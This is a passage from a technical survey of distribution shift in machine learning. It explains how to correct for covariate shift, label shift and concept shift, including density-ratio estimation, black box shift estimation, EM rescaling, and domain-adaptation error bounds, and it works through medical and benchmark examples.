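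D'Amour and colleagues describe the same conflict in studies of treatment effects, where adding covariates makes it more plausible that nothing unmeasured affects both treatment and outcome. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) show in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* that estimating a treatment effect under that assumption reduces to a covariate shift problem. One sensible response to the conflict is to leave out variables that predict which population a case came from but have no bearing on the outcome, such as the scanner model if it affects neither the disease nor the image.

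### Estimating the ratio

So far we have assumed that the weights are known, but in practice the learner has only samples of source and target inputs. The obvious approach is to estimate the two densities separately and divide, but densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions, and a small error in a tiny P(x) becomes a large error in the ratio. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, tried this on 100 source and 1,000 target points whose distributions differed by a shift of 1 in a single coordinate. The error rose sharply as they increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 20. Methods that estimate the ratio directly did better with suitable settings.

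*Kernel mean matching* chooses one weight for each source point so that the weighted source averages of many functions of the input agree with the target averages. The functions come from a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. The results depend heavily on the kernel width, but the method gives weights only at the source points, so there is no simple way to score a width on held-out inputs.

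Sugiyama and colleagues fit the ratio as a function instead. They write it as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on target points,

ŵ(x) = α₁K(x, c₁) + … + α_bK(x, c_b), with every α at least 0

and choose the α's to maximize the average of log ŵ(x) over the target inputs, while holding the average of ŵ(x) over the source inputs at 1. This brings ŵ(x)P(x) as close as possible to Q(x), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The problem has no false optima, and the learner can choose the width of the bumps by cross-validation on target inputs, which are often plentiful. A drawback is that fixing the average at 1 removes the one symptom of target cases outside the source's support.

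A third method trains a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. If c(x) is its estimated probability that x came from the target and the two samples are the same size, then

ŵ(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

This method is convenient because it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. But a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, so the largest weights depend on small differences in probability that few classifiers estimate well.

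Sugiyama and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmark datasets with artificial shifts. On average, their own method reduced test error by 6% compared with training without weights. Separate density estimates increased it by 7% and the classifier by 6%. Kernel mean matching ranged from a 2% reduction to a 20% increase, depending on the kernel width. Even with a moderate number of input variables (7 to 21), badly estimated weights often led to more error than using no weights.

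Lang and colleagues weight each source input in proportion to the number of target inputs that have it as their nearest source input, so they don't need to fit a ratio. This weighting minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The method still assumes that the target's support lies inside the source's. A target patient unlike anyone in the source still adds to the weight of the nearest source patient, however distant.

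### Clipping, powers and averages

*Clipping* lowers every weight above a set ceiling to that ceiling. This limits the variance but biases the estimate, because the clipped examples count for less than their share of the target distribution.

*Flattening*, proposed by Shimodaira, raises the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the normal example, weighting by w(x)^λ turns the source into a normal distribution with mean λm, and the effective sample size becomes n / exp(λ²m²). For m = 2, reducing λ from 1 to 0.5 centres the weighted source on 1, halfway to the target mean, and raises the effective sample size from n/55 to n/2.7.

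Shimodaira showed that whether a partial correction is enough depends on whether the model is misspecified. Since the degree of misspecification is rarely known, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit one linear model for each λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then combine the models. They choose the combination so that its predictions on the target inputs stay close to the fully weighted model's, with a penalty for noise. If the linear model is correct and the penalty grows suitably with the sample size, the combination concentrates on the unweighted end of the range.

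Zhang and colleagues tested this on US birth records, using between 50 and 200 labelled records from 2016 to predict birth weight in 2024. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they measured how much each method's squared error exceeded the best method's. With 200 records, the average gap was 0.0005 square kilograms for their method, 0.0009 without weights and 0.0010 with full weights. The differences are small, but at all four sample sizes full weighting did worse than no weighting, and clipping the top tenth of the weights barely helped. The method's theory assumes a bounded density ratio, so it does not cover a shift between normal distributions with equal variances.

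Unbounded ratios are the subject of the paper by Liu and colleagues. They first estimate a *relative* density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

φ(x) = Q(x) / [(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] = w(x) / [αw(x) + 1 − α]

The relative ratio φ can never exceed 1/α, so it is much easier to fit. They then cap the estimate slightly below 1/α and convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). The cap is necessary because small errors in φ near 1/α become very large errors in w. With α = 0.5, for example, a weight of 9 corresponds to φ = 1.8 and a weight of 99 to φ = 1.98. As the sample grows, the cap rises, and their error bound shrinks to zero if some moment of the weights above the fourth is finite and the relative ratio is smooth enough.

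The method needs a lot of unlabelled data. For the least smooth ratios covered by the analysis, achieving the near-optimal learning rate for every target function considered requires a number of unlabelled inputs that grows as the square of the number of labelled ones. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The method can estimate unbounded ratios, but its error bound contains a moment of the weights, so large weights still increase the bound.

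### Weighting in fewer dimensions

If most of the variation in the weights comes from input features unrelated to the label, a learner could compress the inputs first and compute the weights from the compressed representation. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. They first learn a low-dimensional representation R(x) from labelled source data, then estimate the density ratio of R(x) with a classifier, and finally train a weighted predictor on R(x).

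The representation has to be *sufficient*, meaning that Y is independent of X given R(X). Otherwise the covariate shift assumption can hold for X but fail for R(X). Suppose R merges the medium dose, which cures, with the high dose, which doesn't. At the source hospital, 30% of patients get a medium dose and 20% a high one, so 60% of the merged group recover. At the target hospital, 30% get a medium dose and 60% a high one, so only a third recover. P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, but P(Y|R) differs because more of the merged group get the high dose at the target.

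Merging the low and high doses is harmless, since neither cures anyone. The merged group makes up 70% of patients at both hospitals, so every weight becomes 1, and 100 source patients count as 100 target patients instead of 47. In general, the weight in the compressed space is the average of the original weights over all source inputs with the same R(x). Averaging removes the variation in the weights that is unrelated to the label.

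Jiao and colleagues calculate how much leaving irrelevant inputs out of the weights reduces excess risk, using a model with uniform source inputs, only one of which affects the label. If an irrelevant input's target density is its source density multiplied by 1 + τ(2x − 1), weighting on that input multiplies the leading term of the excess risk by 1 + τ²/3, which equals E_P[w²] for that input. Weighting on ten such inputs with τ = 0.9 multiplies the leading term by about 11.

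In experiments, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on all six datasets. On one artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, it reached 91%. The same representation gave 85% without weights and 82% with weights from the original inputs, so weighting helped only in the compressed space. Results with pretrained networks were much weaker. On photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, the method did worse than every competitor on three of the four targets, including plain training, which reached between 87.5% and 100%. Those photographs may not satisfy covariate shift. Also, a learner without target labels can't check whether a representation that looks sufficient in the source has discarded information needed in the target.

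## Label shift and how to estimate new class frequencies

Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), so correcting it requires only one ratio per class, whereas correcting covariate shift requires a density ratio for every possible input. A learner can usually estimate the class ratios without any target labels.

### Rescaling a classifier's probabilities

Suppose first that we know the new frequencies Q(Y). Bayes' theorem gives

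Q(y | x) = Q(y) P(x | y) / Q(x)

where label shift lets us write P(x | y) in place of Q(x | y). In the source, P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y). Substituting this gives

Q(y | x) = [Q(y) / P(y)] × P(y | x) × [P(x) / Q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so we can drop it and make the probabilities add up to 1 at the end. Writing w(y) for Q(y) / P(y) and numbering the classes from 1 to k,

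Q(y | x) = w(y) P(y | x) / [w(1) P(1 | x) + … + w(k) P(k | x)]

To adapt a classifier, multiply each class's probability by its weight, then divide by the total. The model needs no retraining.

In the outbreak example, pneumonia rose from 1% to 20% of patients, so its weight is 20, and the weight for everyone else is 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81. Before the outbreak, a patient with a cough had pneumonia with probability 0.083. Multiplying each old probability by its weight gives 20 × 0.083 = 1.67 for pneumonia and 0.81 × 0.917 = 0.74 for no pneumonia. The new probability of pneumonia is therefore 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.74) = 69%, the same figure we got by counting patients. A model that flags patients above 50% should now flag anyone whose old probability was above about 4%.

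### Why one number per class is enough

Under label shift, the general weight Q(x, y) / P(x, y) reduces to w(y), because P(x | y) cancels. The weights must average to 1 over the source distribution, so with two classes there is only one unknown.

This avoids most of the problems with large weights. No weight can exceed 1 / P(y), so strict overlap holds as long as every class in the target also occurs in the source. The average squared weight is the sum of Q(y)² / P(y) over the classes, which is 4.6 for the outbreak. A weighted estimate from 10,000 source patients is therefore about as precise as an estimate from 2,200 target patients, regardless of how many features the input has.

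A learner can use the weights to rescale the outputs or to retrain on weighted source examples. Rescaling is often safer for neural networks because, as Byrd and Lipton found, class weights can lose their effect over long training. Both methods require Q(Y), which the clinic with unlabelled January X-rays doesn't have.

### Correcting a count of predictions

The obvious estimate of a class's new frequency is the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls this "classify and count" and uses it as the baseline in *quantification*, a field that estimates class frequencies for their own sake, for example in epidemiology and market research. This estimate is biased whenever false positives and false negatives don't cancel out.

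With two classes the bias is easy to remove. Let a be the hit rate (the share of pneumonia patients the model flags), b the false-alarm rate (the share of other patients it flags), and q the unknown frequency of pneumonia. The share of target patients it flags is

m = aq + b(1 − q), so q = (m − b) / (a − b)

This works because, under label shift, X-rays within each class look the same as before. The model's prediction depends only on the X-ray, so a and b keep their source values.

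If we assume, for illustration, a hit rate of 50%, we can estimate the share of the clinic's January patients who have pneumonia. In August, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia and the model flagged 0.1%, so half its flags were false alarms and the false-positive rate b was about 0.05%. In January the model flags 5% of patients. The estimated share with pneumonia is therefore q = (0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005), or 9.9%, about twice the share the model flags.

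Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes and call it *black box shift estimation*, because it uses nothing about the classifier except its predictions:

1. Split the labelled source data in half and train a classifier on the first half.
2. Run it on the second half and record the confusion matrix C, where C(i, j) is the share of examples with predicted class i and true class j.
3. Run it on the unlabelled target inputs and record μ(i), the share with predicted class i.
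4. Solve the linear system Cw = μ for the weights w.
5. Set any negative weights to zero and retrain on the weighted source examples.

The system holds because μ(i) is the sum over classes j of Q(j) times the probability of predicting i for a member of j. This sum equals the sum over j of C(i, j) w(j). Sampling noise can make the estimated weight of a rare class negative, and training with a negative weight would push the model to make more mistakes on that class.

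The method can still work when the classifier is biased or inaccurate, because C measures the classifier's errors. After submitting the paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since the 1960s to work out disease rates from imperfect screening tests.

A poor classifier makes the estimate noisier. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in m becomes an error of 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10 in q. A sample of a thousand target patients gives a standard error of about 0.016 in m and therefore 0.16 in q, which makes the estimate almost useless. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the same sample gives a standard error of about 0.02 in q.

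For n labelled source examples, N unlabelled target examples and k classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log N / N)

once n is large enough. Here ŵ is the estimate and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is zero when the system has no unique solution. The number of input variables doesn't appear. Even for a perfect classifier, however, σ is only as large as the frequency of the rarest source class. A clinic that sets aside 10,000 August X-rays would have about ten cases of pneumonia from which to estimate a. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when developers can choose.

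### Alternating between probabilities and frequencies

Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed another estimator in 2002, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its hard predictions. If we knew the new frequencies we could rescale the probabilities, and if we had the rescaled probabilities, their average over the target inputs would give the new frequencies. The method alternates between the two:

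1. Start with the source frequencies.
2. Rescale the classifier's probabilities for every target input, using the current frequencies.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities of each class over the target inputs, and take these averages as the new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

In the outbreak, 26% of target patients cough. The source probabilities of pneumonia are 8.3% with a cough and 0.11% without one, so the first estimate of the pneumonia rate is the average 0.26 × 8.3% + 0.74 × 0.11% = 2.2%. The next estimates are 4.6%, 8.3%, 12.4%, 15.7% and 17.8%, and they converge to the correct 20%. The corrected count gives the same answer in one step: (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20.

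This procedure is an instance of *expectation–maximization* (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables, which here are the target labels. Each round raises the likelihood of the target inputs, measured by the sum over target inputs of

log[w(1) P(1 | x) + … + w(k) P(k | x)]

This function is concave in the new frequencies, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The two estimators agree in the example because a cough is the only input. With richer inputs, EM can use the difference between predicted probabilities of 51% and 99%, while black box estimation with hard predictions counts both patients as positive.

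### When the data determine the frequencies

Both methods work only if different mixtures of classes produce different distributions of inputs. Suppose the classes are three diseases, which make 10%, 50% and 90% of patients cough, and the only input is whether a patient coughs. If half the target patients cough, all the target patients could have the second disease, or half could have the first and half the third, and even unlimited data would not show which.

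Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the class distributions P(x | 1), …, P(x | k), with the new class frequencies as the proportions. The general condition for these proportions to be unique is that the distributions are *linearly independent*, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) assumes linear independence for this reason. With two classes, this condition only requires that the distributions differ.

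Black box estimation requires the stronger condition that the confusion matrix C be invertible. If a class is so rare in the source that the classifier never predicts it, C has a row of zeros and can't be inverted, even if the class looks distinctive. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting hard predictions, or merging the classes that the model can't separate. The clinic can use source data alone to check, before any shift occurs, whether the method could work.

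### Calibration

The likelihood method assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose nothing has shifted, so 10.8% of patients cough and 1% have pneumonia, but an overconfident model gives coughing patients a 50% chance of pneumonia instead of 8.3%. Iterating the steps above then gives an estimate of 11%. If the model flags everyone who coughs, the corrected count still gives 1%, because it uses the model's measured error rates rather than its probabilities.

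A classifier is *canonically calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same list of class probabilities, the true class frequencies match that list. Such a classifier needn't use all the information the input contains about the label. Lecestre shows that, given canonical calibration and linear independence, the method's total error in the estimated frequencies shrinks like √(k log(n/k) / n) for n target inputs, the same rate as with the true probabilities, though possibly with a worse constant. Calibrating each class's probability separately is a weaker condition and doesn't seem to be enough.

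Calibration alone isn't enough. A model that predicts the source class frequencies for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs contain no information about who is ill, so it violates the independence condition.

According to Lecestre, earlier studies found that the likelihood method outperforms black box estimation only when the classifier is well calibrated. Developers therefore usually recalibrate on held-out source data first. *Survival analysis under label shift* notes that the results depend greatly on the calibration method.

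### Experiments and robust estimators

Lipton and colleagues simulated label shift by resampling MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They first tested whether a black box classifier's predictions reveal a shift, using 20,000 images each for training, validation and testing. When they removed half the fives from the training and validation sets, a test comparing the classifier's predictions detected the change more often than a standard test on the raw images.

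They then estimated the weights and compared the results with a version of kernel mean matching that chooses one weight per class. That method inverts a matrix with a row for every example, so they could run it on at most about 8,000 images, and its error fell more slowly as the dataset grew. Black box estimation did worse than the baseline on extremely small datasets because it uses half the labels for the confusion matrix. On CIFAR-10, they gave one class a share from 0 to 100% and averaged the results over all ten choices of class. The corrected classifiers predicted better than unweighted ones.

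Class frequencies are easier to estimate with ten classes than with many. In *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, Kimura (2025) also used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and estimated the confusion matrix from 5,000 held-out images, or 50 per class for a matrix with 10,000 entries. The classes were equally common in the source data, and in the target data the frequency of class i was proportional to 1/i^1.1.

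Kimura measured the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated class frequencies, which for black box estimation was 0.11 on CIFAR-10 but 1.62 on CIFAR-100. Assuming no shift would have given about 1.1 on CIFAR-100, so black box estimation did worse there than no correction. A maximum-likelihood estimator had an error of 0.71.

Kimura's own method reached 0.22 and raised accuracy to 78%, compared with 73% for maximum likelihood. It connects classes with similar names or images in a graph, then makes their estimated frequencies and error patterns more similar. It also gives a range of plausible frequencies instead of a single estimate. A wrong graph can bias the estimates, since similar classes may not be equally common, but Kimura proves that this bias shrinks in proportion to the sample size.

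The absolute errors between two sets of class frequencies can't add up to more than 2, yet Kimura reports 2.10 for EM on CIFAR-100. EM should also reach the same answer as the maximum-likelihood estimator if both receive the same probabilities, so at least the comparison between those two methods looks faulty.

Lecestre studies a different kind of robustness, to target inputs that come from none of the known classes. If a share λ of the inputs is contaminated in this way, the bound on the squared error grows by at most a constant times λ, whatever the contamination looks like. This supports Saerens and colleagues' observation that EM seemed more robust than the confusion matrix method. With 10 classes and 10,000 inputs, contamination well below 0.7% makes little difference to the bound. But some constants in the proof are in the millions, so the theorem indicates how the error grows but gives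 little information about its size.

### Prediction sets that need no new frequencies

Some systems return a set of plausible labels for each input. One way to build the set is to score how badly the input fits each class and include every class whose score is below a threshold. If each class has its own threshold, set at the 90th percentile of the scores of its true members in the source data, the sets will contain the right label for about 90% of the inputs in each class.

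Under label shift these thresholds stay valid without correction, because the distribution of scores within each class does not change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* checks this on simulated data with 10 and 60 classes. Coverage of the worst class stayed at about 89%. A correction based on the density ratio of the inputs, which would suit covariate shift, reduced it to between 80% and 87%.

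The thresholds can fail badly under other shifts. When the same study applied an action-recognition model to data from a different sensor, the sets contained the right label only 49% of the time, and almost never for the worst class. The study's remedy is to collect labels from the target data. To guarantee 90% coverage for all 60 classes at once with 95% confidence, its procedure needs at least 74 labelled examples per class, or 4,440 in total, to set a finite threshold for every class.

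### Classes missing from the source

Label shift assumes that the learner has seen every class. In *open-set label shift*, the target data contain a new class, such as a disease that didn't exist when the clinic trained its model. The class frequencies are then no longer identifiable, even for the old classes.

In the outbreak, 26% of patients cough. This fits a mix of 20% pneumonia and 80% healthy, but it fits equally well with 10% pneumonia, 40% healthy and 50% a new disease that makes 26% of its patients cough. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generalize this construction in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*. They shrink all the known frequencies by the same factor, and the new class accounts for the rest. This is always possible because the new class may have any distribution.

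Some methods restore identifiability by assuming that the frequencies are already known. Others assume that certain inputs can come only from particular classes, which fails for many common distributions, including the normal. Liu and colleagues instead restrict how the classes may differ. If f₀ is the input density of one known class, every other class, including the new one, must have a density of the form

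f(x) = f₀(x) × exp(α + β · φ(x))

where the researcher picks the features φ(x) and the data determine α and β. This blocks the construction above, because a mixture of several such densities does not generally have the same form. The classes may overlap, and the method also gives confidence intervals for their frequencies. Everything depends on the formula holding for a class that nobody has labelled, so the source data can't confirm it.

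### Continuous outcomes

Label shift is harder to correct when the label is continuous, such as survival time, because the weight Q(y) / P(y) is then a function of y rather than one number per class. Estimating this function means solving an integral equation in which small errors in the estimated input distribution can become large errors in the weights.

The solution may not be unique. *Survival analysis under label shift* gives an example with one input Z, equal to 1 or 2, and a survival time T. In the source, log T is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is twice as large when Z = 2. Z therefore indicates how far T is from 1, but not in which direction. If we measure T in years, patients who survive two years and patients who survive six months have the same distribution of Z. A target population in which log T has mean μ has the same input distribution as one in which it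 has mean −μ, so the data can't show whether survival times have become longer or shorter.

The paper solves this by assuming a parametric model for survival in the target and giving conditions under which different parameters produce different data. It applies the method to liver transplants, with privately insured patients as the source and patients on Medicaid or Medicare as the target.

### Small changes within the classes

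P(X|Y) rarely stays exactly fixed. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, infection rates changed at the same time as treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself.

When a class is rare, even a small change in how common a symptom is among other patients can badly distort the estimate. Suppose pneumonia stays at 1% but a cold raises the cough rate among everyone else from 10% to 15%. Now 15.75% of patients cough, and the corrected count puts the pneumonia rate at (0.1575 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 7.2%, which the clinic would mistake for an outbreak.

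A learner can sometimes detect such a violation. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source inputs by the estimated class weights and checking whether they then look like the target inputs. In this example the check misses the violation, because a pneumonia rate of 7.2% would produce exactly the observed rate of coughing. The check would work better with more detailed inputs that differ between a cold and pneumonia.

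González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift to test six quantification methods. Many methods that worked well under label shift did badly under other kinds, and none worked well under all of them. Lipton and colleagues were more optimistic and recommended black box estimation as one of the first methods to try, even when label shift doesn't hold.

RLSbench tests that advice on a large scale. Garg and colleagues used 14 datasets of images, text and tables to form 56 pairs of naturally different source and target domains, such as two hospitals, or photographs and sketches. They then resampled the target classes at random, with five levels of severity (including none) and two draws at each level. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs to compare 13 popular adaptation methods with a *source-only* classifier, which ignores the target data.

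The adaptation methods often helped when the class frequencies barely changed. Under the most severe changes, all of them except Noisy Student, a form of self-training, did worse than a classifier trained only on source data. The reason is easiest to explain for methods that make source and target inputs look alike to the model. If the source is half cats and half dogs but the target is 90% cats and 10% dogs, such a method has to make 40 of every 100 target pictures look like dogs to the model, even though all 40 are cats.

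Garg and colleagues added two corrections that work with almost any method. Before each pass through the data, they resample the source to balance its classes and resample the target to balance the classes that the model currently predicts. After training, they estimate the target frequencies with a label shift estimator and rescale the classifier's probabilities.

The corrections often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when class frequencies changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same. Older methods with these corrections also beat methods designed for this problem, including one based on *generalized label shift*, which assumes P(X|Y) stays fixed only for a learned representation of the inputs. No combination was best in every case, but the source-only classifier with rescaled probabilities did best overall on text.

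These results support Lipton and colleagues' advice, at least for natural differences like those in the benchmark. The estimators were not guaranteed to work here because P(X|Y) had changed, but rescaling still helped under severe shifts. It slightly hurt a few methods when the class frequencies had barely changed, which fits Lipton and colleagues' suggestion to correct a classifier only after a test has found a likely shift.

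## Concept shift: when the relation between inputs and labels changes

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the best prediction for an input in the source may be wrong for the same input in the target. Corrections for covariate shift and label shift each rely on a conditional distribution that stays fixed, but under concept shift nothing is assumed to stay fixed. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, remarks that this makes it hard to say anything specific about concept shift, and that the literature on it is much more diverse.

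### Rival definitions

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift narrowly. If the input causes the label, concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed; if the label causes the input, it means that P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays fixed. They give no name to shifts in which both factors change. They thought such shifts were rare, and so hard to handle that they wrote, "we currently consider them impossible to solve".

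In the anticausal case, a shift can count as concept shift even though no prediction needs to change, because P(X|Y) can change when P(Y|X) doesn't. In the dose example, 30% of patients recover at both hospitals, so P(Y) is the same. Among patients who don't recover, the share on a high dose rises from 29% to 86%, so P(X|Y) is different, but the recovery rate at each dose stays the same. An anticausal problem with the same numbers would count as concept shift.

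Concept shift is usually called "concept drift" when data arrive as a stream. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) applies the term to any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. In its example, a reader looking for an apartment wants news about dwelling houses and ignores articles on holiday homes. The reader then buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses no longer are.

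Most later authors use the broader definition, which suits prediction better because the best prediction depends on P(Y|X), not on P(X). This definition includes some shifts that are easy to correct. The pneumonia outbreak changed P(Y|X), but a learner who knew that P(X|Y) was fixed could calculate the new probabilities. Concept shift is hard to correct when nobody knows what stayed the same.

### A changed rule or a missing variable

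P(Y|X) can change because people start applying the label differently. If doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130, patients with readings in between are now diagnosed with it, even though their blood pressure hasn't changed. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give the example of food stamps in *When Shift Happens* (2025). Eligibility rules differ between US states, so a household may qualify in one state while an identical household in another does not. If the new rule is public and the old records contain the measurements it uses, a developer can relabel the source data and retrain without any target labels. This won't work for the newspaper reader, whose tastes follow no published rule.

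P(Y|X) can also change because a relevant variable is missing from X. Suppose that at some input x, P(Y=1) is 0.8 when a hidden factor is present and 0.3 when it is absent. In the source, half the people with this input have the factor, so

P(Y=1 | x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

In the target only 10% of them have it, so

Q(Y=1 | x) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

The mechanism did not change, but the accuracy of a model that learned to predict the more likely label, 1, falls from 55% to 35%. A model given the factor as an input would predict 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. Its accuracy would be 75% in the source and 71% in the target, without retraining.

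If the hidden factor U is among the inputs, the example is a covariate shift, because P(Y|X, U) is fixed and only the distribution of inputs changes. If U is missing, the same events are a concept shift. This requires P(U|X) to change and U to carry information about the label that X does not. Whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded.

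Some authors try to separate the two causes. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) distinguishes a change in "hidden context", such as a changing climate that a model has no data on, from a change in the function that generates the data, and calls only the latter "concept drift". According to Gama and colleagues, "virtual drift" originally meant a change that comes from an incomplete representation of the data. The distinction is sensible, but a learner that sees only X and Y can't apply it, because a fall from 0.55 to 0.35 looks the same whether the factor became rarer or the mechanism changed.

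Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden variables usually affect both the inputs and the label. When the distribution of such a variable, U, changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once. P(X, Y|U) stays fixed, but nobody can observe it. In their simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, but the mean of U differs between environments, and a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards.

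### How dropping features can destroy covariate shift

Even if developers record every relevant variable, they often drop some or compress the inputs. Label shift is still label shift after either step, so a learner can correct for it using only a count of a classifier's hard predictions.

Tasche shows that the corresponding shortcut fails under covariate shift. Suppose a classifier flags patients on a medium or high dose, and only flagged patients recover. Their recovery rate is 60% at the source hospital but one third at the target hospital, where 90% of patients are flagged. The shortcut uses the source rate, so it gives an overall recovery rate of 0.9 × 60% = 54% at the target hospital, when the true rate is 0.9 × 1/3 = 30%.

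Jiao and colleagues needed their compressed representation to be sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information the inputs contain about the label. Tasche proves that sufficiency in the source is also necessary for covariate shift to still hold after compression for every target distribution that satisfies overlap. The proof uses parts of the source as targets. If age is an input, for example, the source patients over 60 differ from all source patients only by covariate shift, and the same is true of any other group defined by its inputs. If the reduced features predict the label equally well in all these groups, the discarded information can't have mattered for predicting it.

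A yes-or-no prediction is almost never sufficient, because when a continuous input such as age affects the risk, P(Y=1|X) takes many values and two categories can't represent them all. A reduction that isn't sufficient may still preserve covariate shift for a particular target, but the learner would need target labels to find out.

### Bounding the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error without assuming that P(Y|X) is fixed. For 0-1 loss and any classifier h in a chosen class,

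R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + D + λ

D is a distance between the two input distributions. Take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. D is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the joint error of the best shared classifier h\*, the one with the lowest sum of source and target error:

λ = R(h\*, P) + R(h\*, Q)

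The proof takes three steps:

1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h\* is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on the target at most D more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, so at most R(h, P) + R(h\*, P) of the time.

Adding these up gives R(h, P) + D, plus the two errors of h\*, which make up λ.

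A learner can estimate the source error from source labels, and D from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues approximate D by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But λ can't be estimated without target labels, because it includes R(h\*, Q), the error rate on those labels. If cats and dogs swap labels, the source error and D both stay at zero while λ goes from 0 to 1. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They leave λ out of their experiments on Amazon reviews, on the reasonable ground that positive words are positive whatever the product.

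λ is also a poor measure of concept shift because it includes ordinary noise. At the input with the hidden factor, the best prediction is wrong 45% of the time in the source. Even with no shift at all, λ would be 0.90 and the bound on the target error would be 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35, which says nothing.

Reducing D seems like a way to lower the bound, and many methods try to do so by learning a representation in which source and target inputs look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how this can backfire. In their example, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A single rule that assigns label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct on both domains, so λ is 0.

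Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so D is 0. But source points now have label 1 above 1/2, and target points have label 1 below it, so the alignment has created a concept shift. Any classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one of the domains, so λ is 1, and a lower source error means a higher target error.

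### When concept shift has no definite size

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a direct measure of concept shift, the average difference between P(Y=1|x) and Q(Y=1|x). They compute this average over the source inputs and again over the target inputs, then use the smaller value. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that this kind of average may have no definite value when the two distributions have different supports.

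For example, 10% of target patients might receive a very high dose that no source patient receives, which leaves the source P(Y|X) undefined at that dose. If none of these patients recover and the other doses work as before, the average difference in recovery probability between source and target, taken over target patients, can be anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on the value chosen for the undefined probability.

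Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They use *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

1. Pair source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs, plus β times a penalty for departing from random pairing, is as small as possible. This minimum is the covariate shift, S_X.
2. For each pair of a source input x and a target input x′, measure the distance between P(Y|x) and Q(Y|x′). For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference in the probability of "yes".
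3. Average these distances over the pairs. The result is the concept shift, S_Y|X.

The definition uses P(Y|X) only at inputs that occur in the source and Q(Y|X) only at inputs that occur in the target, so both are defined. A β above zero guarantees a unique best pairing. If the input distributions are identical and β is zero, each input is paired with itself and the definition reduces to the old measure.

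The resulting bound is

R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + L₁L₂ S_X + L₃ S_Y|X

where L₁ limits how fast the model's output can change as the input moves, and L₂ and L₃ limit how fast the loss can change with the prediction and the true label. L₂ and L₃ are both 1 for absolute error. The bound covers regression, several classes and noisy labels.

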